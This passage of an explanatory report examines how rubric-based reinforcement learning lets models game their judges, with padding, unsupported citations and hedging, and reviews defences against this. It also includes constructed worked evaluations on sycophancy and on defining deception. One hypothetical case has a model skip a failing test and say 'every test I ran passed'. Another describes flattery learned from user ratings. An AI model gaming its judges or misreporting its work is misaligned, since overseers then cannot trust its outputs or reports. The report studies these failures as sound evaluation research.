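Rubric training added 11.7 points on average, after imitation had already added 22. Revising the rubric items added at most 2 points compared with keeping the search-based items fixed. A short test used one general rubric for every question. In that test, the score on ScholarQA-CS2, which tests literature synthesis and counts citations, rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but the other three scores fell.

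Shao and colleagues also admit that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. One cause they suspect is that the models learned the training judge's preferences.

### Rising scores, falling quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model four times, once for each pairing of medical or science questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of rubric items newly credited by the training judge that all three other models rejected.

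With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the model was mostly learning to fool the judge. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% without climbing. The two models' scores on HealthBench also diverged. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their scores give 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

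The judges' errors were of three kinds, about equally common. They gave full credit when only part of a compound item was met, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of error as the weak one, about a seventh as often.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained on the strong judge's scores to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

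| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

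Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a task closer to research writing. They trained models on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on 368 ResearchQA questions that were not in the training data. According to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge not used in training, the largest model met 67.5% of the rubric at its peak, near step 200, but only about 46% at step 600. Over the last 200 steps, the training judge's score still averaged about 88%. By then every answer ran to the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Greater strictness alone would not explain the fall in Claude's scores, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout. Some of the fall may reflect answers that broke off unfinished.

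In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in a judge to see whether a model would discover it. The judge added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight experiments the model found the feature, after 68 to 478 steps, and the score without the bonus then stalled or fell. One model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without it and 42.8 for the untrained model. Models found a feature sooner if it already tended to occur in good answers. This result is tentative, since it rests on only six cases, but it suggests that models may quickly find a judge's bias toward many citations and clear headings, because good reviews tend to have both.

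*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reward hacking was less severe when small judges reasoned before scoring, but quality still declined as training went on.

A developer who never trains a model can run into the same problem by tuning a prompt, or choosing among drafts, to raise a judge's scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), in which exploiting the evaluation produced a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases, while the legitimate pass rate was 68.1%.

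All the held-out judges in these experiments were models too, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with medical and science experts on answers from older models. The panel's agreement with the experts (macro-F1) was 79 to 81 out of 100, and that of the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was 75 to 76. The weak judge was far easier to exploit even though it scored only a few points lower, so agreement with experts on ordinary texts is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

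### What to expect in research writing

Most of these experiments used answers to questions, not whole reviews, so some of what follows is extrapolation.

Padding is the best documented distortion. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Items that reward included content carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the rewarding items, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the penalising items.

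Models can also earn reward for citations that don't support their claims. DR Tulu has a supplementary citation reward, with 60% of the weight on whether sources support the claims and 40% on whether the citations point to real retrieved passages. If every claim in a review needs a source and cites a real passage that doesn't support it, the review would earn 0.4, compared with 0 if it had no citations. A model can also get perfect support by copying sentences from its sources, which DR Tulu gives as an example of what a negative item can suppress. DR Tulu also reports that switching off the citation reward made little difference to results, so the reward probably did little harm here.

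If a judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim, we should expect a model trained on its scores to write formulaic gap sections. For example, "Future work should examine diverse populations" is on topic for almost any item about gaps. No experiment has tested this directly, but Yang and colleagues found that late in training the held-out judge accepted 52% of items about limitations and 42% of items about comparisons, compared with 60% of items that asked for examples.

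Hedging has similar causes. Mahmoud and colleagues' model met 25.6% of the items asking for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% after it. The equivalent in a review is to warn after every finding that the evidence is limited, so the reader can't tell which findings are weak. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which models learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly because the judge had doubted that kind of answer.

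The evidence is weakest for the claim that training makes models converge on fashionable directions. Yang and colleagues' model became more predictable in its word choice, but that is little evidence that its ideas did too. Still, DR Tulu's permanent items come from web search results, so an answer that covers widely discussed work will probably meet more of them. If the judge shares the preference for mainstream work that Lahlou and colleagues saw in Claude, training would strengthen that preference.

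There is no such evidence for conceptual analysis. A developer could use the fine-tuned argument judge described earlier as a reward, but that judge mostly learned to reject bad critiques, so a model might score well just by not sounding like a bad critique.

### Defences

The simplest defence is a better training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the strong judge cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Developers use weak judges because strong ones are much more expensive.

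A held-out judge can reveal hacking if it doesn't share the training judge's preferences. Some of Wang and colleagues' hacked models scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test with a model judge, perhaps because that judge rewarded the same tricks. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that combining judges into a jury doesn't remove the doubts they share. The developer should also avoid relying too often on the held-out judge to choose between versions of the model, or it will become part of the training.

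Testing on fresh topics can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but not that it has learned what the judge scores highly, because a template works on any topic. The training judge's 88% in Yang and colleagues' experiment was on fresh questions.

Expert spot checks have the least published evidence to support them, although they are the only direct check on whether the model judges are right. Human experts did not rate the trained model's texts in any of these divergence experiments. Experts could compare answers from an early and a late version of the model without knowing which is which. If they preferred the early version as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained model, about 30 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference.

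When rubrics put only 8.6% of their weight on faults, an obvious response is to penalise errors more, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that test for future work. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, and it began to put Python code in its answers. The code became rarer after the revised rubric added an item against irrelevant code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a related idea from mathematics, where rubric items penalise spurious steps that checking the final answer would miss.

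There is better evidence for changing the items during training. Yang and colleagues ignored a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no trick worked every time. With about half the items missing, the held-out score over the last 200 steps averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5, so this slows the hacking but doesn't stop it. Dropping near-duplicates together worked better still. If two items both reward clear organisation and each is dropped separately with a 50% chance, at least one remains 75% of the time.

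Giving more weight to the rubric items on which answers differ most led to a lower score than leaving the weights unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% on a hard version of HealthBench). DR Tulu uses much the same rule to choose which items to keep, apparently with good results. It also keeps adding new items, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested the two practices separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

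Finally, a developer can stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs no outside judge, but it uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect faults in the rubric.

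### Mastered or merely satisfied?

A model can score high on a benchmark because it has learned to review literature or because it has learned what the scoring rewards. To tell which, an evaluator can change parts of the test that should not matter and check whether the score stays high. A model that has learned to review literature should still do well if other experts write a new rubric for the same questions, if a different judge marks the answers, or if a strict word limit removes the benefit of padding. The evaluator can also check which rubric items account for the gain. Improvement on comparisons and limitations is more convincing than improvement on disclaimers and layout.

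She can also test the benchmark by writing a text that names every topic in the rubric but explains none of them. If that text scores well, high scores are weak evidence that a model can explain the topics.

DR Tulu shows why such checks are worthwhile. It scored 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, while GPT-5 with search scored 74.8. Shao and colleagues then tested both on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. They had prepared the questions with medical experts and never used them in training. DR Tulu was competitive in how well its sources supported its claims, but GPT-5 recovered more of the facts the experts had listed. Rubric training seems to have taught the small model to cite and combine sources well, but ScholarQA-CS2 overstated how good its answers were.

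## A worked evaluation in AI safety

The methods described so far also work in AI safety, but four features of the field change how an evaluator should apply them. Much of the literature consists of preprints, forum posts and AI developers' reports on their own models. Results go out of date within months. Researchers use the main terms differently, and many of the few people qualified to judge a text have already taken a side.

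### How the field changes the criteria

It is better to grade each source by how much the reader has to take on trust than to exclude all unreviewed sources. Excluding them would rule out too much, including Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an online essay that discusses at length how to judge conceptual safety research. Anyone can assess the essay's arguments by reading them. A preprint with public code and data requires more trust until somebody repeats the experiment. A developer's claim that its new model is safer, made without releasing data, requires the most.

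Sources can also share a weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Together the papers look convincing, but much less so if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be more common in AI-written research, because copies of one model share their training. A judge should therefore check which models, datasets and assumptions the cited studies share.

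A review should say when the models were released as well as when the papers were published. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues) appeared in August 2026, but one of the four small models tested, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024.

Sycophancy, roughly a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, is a good example of a disputed term. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some researchers measure whether a model accepts false claims. Others measure whether it takes the user's side in a personal conflict, supports her political views, or fails to question how she describes her situation. A review that reports "a 50% reduction in sycophancy" should specify which of these behaviors became less common.

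Judges who already hold a side are harder to deal with. Carlsmith observes that experts disagree about which existing research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is good. Some think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. An evaluator can't remove these views, but she can have judges write them down before reading, choose judges from more than one side, and report their scores separately.

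### Can agents judge their own research?

Forethought's *Design sketches* argues for AI tools that analyse strategic questions, partly because AI progress may become too fast for people to follow. Someone would still have to judge the analyses. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, because he thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging it.

He therefore recommends also looking at how a text was produced. A detective may believe an alibi for its detail and consistency only if she thinks the suspect couldn't have invented so much detail. Models can invent detail easily, so an evaluator should ask for the search logs and rejected drafts.

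A model's verdict on its own work is weak evidence. According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader can usually check a model's claim that a particular thing is missing from a paper, but can't check a claim that nothing is missing.

Cooper and colleagues cite the Frontier Risk Report (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One section is titled "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". By contrast, METR describes agents as exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches are easy to try. It bases this claim on public anecdotes as well as its own tests.

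### Two papers that the experts rejected

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. Neither original paper was public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. An author of each original paper, who knew the question unusually well, then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission.

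The first question was whether developers can separate and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. David Africa gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. He thought the traits looked hand-picked, and he couldn't easily tell what the agent had done. He also suspected that the paper's main measure was circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

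The second question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Viet Nguyen gave the agent's paper on this question a score of 1, a strong rejection. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also thought the method the agent recommended instead came from earlier work.

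The agents' literature reviews impressed both authors, and Nguyen praised the paper's honest account of its limitations. But the finished papers cited only 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.

The agents also had models review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the experts found. But it listed the decisive faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An evaluator should therefore ask a model judge which single fault matters most. The reviewer never saw a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything.

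Two papers are a small sample. The experts knew that an AI had written them, and had also answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. Still, his objections and Nguyen's are specific enough for others to check, and Kirgis and colleagues published both reviews. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

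### A constructed review: what reduces sycophancy?

The texts, experts and scores in the two examples that follow are constructed, but the studies they discuss are real.

A team wants to make its chatbot less sycophantic and asks a deep research agent for a 1,500-word review of methods for doing so. Expert A develops such methods, and Expert B studies how chatbots affect their users. Before either sees the review, they list 12 papers it should cite and the findings that matter most.

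Ma and colleagues asked models a question and then either pushed back without a reason or supplied evidence. Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at correcting their mistakes. On one fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama 3.1 abandon correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers about 50 points less often when it saw evidence.

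In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. The paper reports that this "counterfactual" prompting reduced sycophancy to near zero without making the models ignore evidence. Simply telling models not to be sycophantic helped less and could backfire.

The agent's review contains this passage:

> Training four models to resist pressure made them all yield less to users, but often made them worse at accepting evidence (Ma et al., 2026). Counterfactual prompting avoids this side effect because it leaves the model's weights unchanged (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026).

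**The reference check.** An assistant finds that every cited paper exists. The review dates a well-known paper by Sharma and others to 2023, while Ma and colleagues date it to 2024 and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) dates it to 2025. Preprints often have several dates, so the assistant doesn't count the mismatch as an error. The review also cites *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) for the claim that over half of responses are sycophantic in some domains, but that paper takes the claim from an earlier one by Malmqvist, so she gives the citation only partial credit.

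Sixteen of the 20 citations count as support (a precision of 0.80), and 14 of the 18 claims have full support (a recall of 0.78). The review cites 9 of the experts' 12 papers (0.75).

**The scores.** The experts and a model judge work separately. The judge also receives the full text of every cited paper.

| Item | Weight | Expert A | Expert B | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says which kind of sycophancy each main study measured | +4 | No | No | No |
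| Covers training, prompting and steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it answers) | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names and dates the models behind the main results | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that resisting pressure can make a model worse at accepting evidence | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why counterfactual prompting avoided this cost, in a way that fits both studies | +4 | Yes | No | No |
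| Gives less weight to results that outsiders can't check | +3 | No | No | No |
| Says whether the results apply to questions without a right answer | +3 | No | No | No |
| Names a gap that a researcher could act on | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the search date and tools | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misreports a study's result | −4 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score (out of 30 points)** | | **0.67** | **0.53** | **0.40** |

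The item about questions without a right answer is there because a personal dilemma has no correct answer for a model to abandon. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) explains that this makes sycophancy hard to measure, and that a method that works on factual questions may not work on advice.

The experts quickly settle their own disagreement. Expert B points out that steering also leaves a model's weights unchanged, yet Ma and colleagues found the same drawback with steering, so the review's explanation doesn't fit both studies. Expert A withdraws the 4 points, and both experts are now at 0.53.

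Only the model judge applied the penalty, so the evaluator prompts it for the exact claim it penalized and the evidence against that claim. The judge returns the phrase "all four tested models" as the claim and the paper's results for Qwen3-8B as the evidence.

She opens the paper and finds that the judge is right. Training to resist pressure made Qwen3-8B yield *more* on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 percentage points. The experts had relied on the abstract, which doesn't mention this, and the assistant had stopped reading at a passage about Llama 3.1. The evaluator changes "all four" to "three of the four" and runs the judge again. The judge no longer applies the penalty, so it was probably responding to the error.

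The error could matter to the team. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned 17% of its correct answers under pressure, while the other models abandoned 50% to 74%. If the team's chatbot already resists pressure well, the training might make it worse, although one model is weak evidence for this.

If no document could have settled the dispute, the evaluator would have shown a third expert the item and the passage, but not the earlier verdicts.

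With the penalty, both experts' scores fall to 0.40. Citation precision falls to 0.75 and recall to 0.72. The review also fails two mandatory items because it doesn't say what the studies measured and gives an explanation that one of the studies contradicts. The team can use the review as a reading list but shouldn't choose a method based on it.

The judge now has the same score as the experts, but a single review says little about its reliability.

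### A constructed analysis: when does a model deceive?

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires an intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a standard philosophical view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Park and others instead define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls their definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

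A model writes an analysis that proposes a compromise:

> A model deceives a user if (1) its output leads her to believe something false, (2) the model does not treat that belief as true elsewhere, and (3) it produced the output because the output would lead her to believe it.

According to the analysis, this definition covers every kind of dishonesty a developer needs to guard against. The definition is therefore an explication with a practical purpose, and a conflict with ordinary usage would not refute it. Experts C and D test it on three cases.

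A model whose training data predates the discovery of a flaw in a piece of software tells a user that the software is secure, and the user believes it. The second condition fails because the model treats the claim as true everywhere, so the definition correctly doesn't count this honest mistake as deception.

A user asks whether the model's code works. The model skips the test it expects to fail and answers, "Every test I ran passed," to make her think the code works. All three conditions hold, so the definition correctly counts the answer as deception even though it is true.

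In an example of flattery, a user says she is proud of a proof that contains an error, and the model calls the proof correct. When given the same proof without that comment, the model finds the error. It learned to praise people's work because users rated praise more highly.

Flattery exposes two problems with the definition. The user already believed her proof was correct, so the output didn't lead her to believe it. The author can fix this by adding "or to go on believing". The word "because" in the third condition is a more serious problem. If it refers to the model's aim when it answers, flattery may not meet the condition, since the model may be aiming only to please. If it also covers the model's training, flattery might meet the condition. But the ratings rewarded the model for pleasing users, and it is unclear whether that is the same as rewarding it for causing false beliefs.

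The experts also need to test the second condition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. The experts can therefore give the model the proof twenty times without comment. If it nearly always finds the error, they can reasonably say that it doesn't treat the proof as correct. If it finds the error half the time, it has no settled view, and they need another example.

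**Rating a critique.** A critic writes:

> The definition does not cover a model that praises flawed work because training rewarded it for pleasing people. Such a model leaves users with false beliefs, even though it can recognise that they are false. A developer who relied on the definition would clear this model when she should distrust it.

Expert C believes that deception requires an intention, and Expert D prefers a definition like Park's. They rate the critique independently.

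| | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strength | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall** | **0.35** | **0.55** |

Neither gives full marks for strength, because the definition might cover this model if "because" is read more broadly. Both also mark down the last sentence as an exaggeration, since a model that plans its deceptions is surely more dangerous than one that flatters.

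Experts C and D disagree about strength. Expert C thinks the author can reply that flattery is a different fault from deception. Expert D points out that the author claimed that the analysis covers every kind of dishonesty a developer needs to guard against, and so can't give this reply without narrowing the claim. This is a point about the text, so Expert C may revise her rating without changing her view of deception. She raises her strength rating to 0.60 and her overall rating to 0.50.

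The analysis separates deception from error and recognises that true statements can deceive. But it doesn't do what it claims, and the third condition of its definition is ambiguous on the point where researchers disagree. It also omits Park's definition, which the experts listed as a rival. The author should say what "because" means and either extend the definition to flattery or limit the claim to planned deception. Until then, a developer shouldn't use the definition to classify incidents.

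### How long it takes

These are rough estimates in hours of work, added up over everyone involved.

| | Full version | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | | |
| List the key papers and findings | 2 | 0.5 |
| Write and test the rubric | 6 | 1 |
| Check the references | 3.5 | 1 |
| Read and score the review | 3 | 1.5 |
| Set up and run the model judge | 1 | 0.5 |
| Settle disagreements and write the verdict | 1.5 | 0.5 |
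| **Total** | **17** | **5** |
| **Analysis** | | |
| List rival definitions and known objections | 2 | 0.5 |
| Read the analysis and test the definition | 2 | 1 |
| Collect critiques | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rate the critiques | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discuss and write the verdict | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** |

The estimates allow ten minutes per citation, an hour and a half for each expert to score the review, and ten minutes for each expert to rate a critique. The full version uses two experts and six critiques, and the small-team version uses one expert and three critiques. Evaluating a second review on the same topic would take about 9 hours instead of 17, because the evaluator can reuse the rubric and the list of papers. She should update both every few months.

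For the review, the small team keeps only the four items weighted +4 or +5 and the penalty for misreporting. It checks only the half-dozen citations behind the review's recommendations, but it reads those papers' results tables as well as their abstracts, which would have caught the error about Qwen3-8B.

Losing the second expert matters most. If Expert A had worked alone, only the model judge would have flagged the explanation of counterfactual prompting. A lone expert should therefore record her scores before she sees the judge's, then check the sources for every item on which the two differ.
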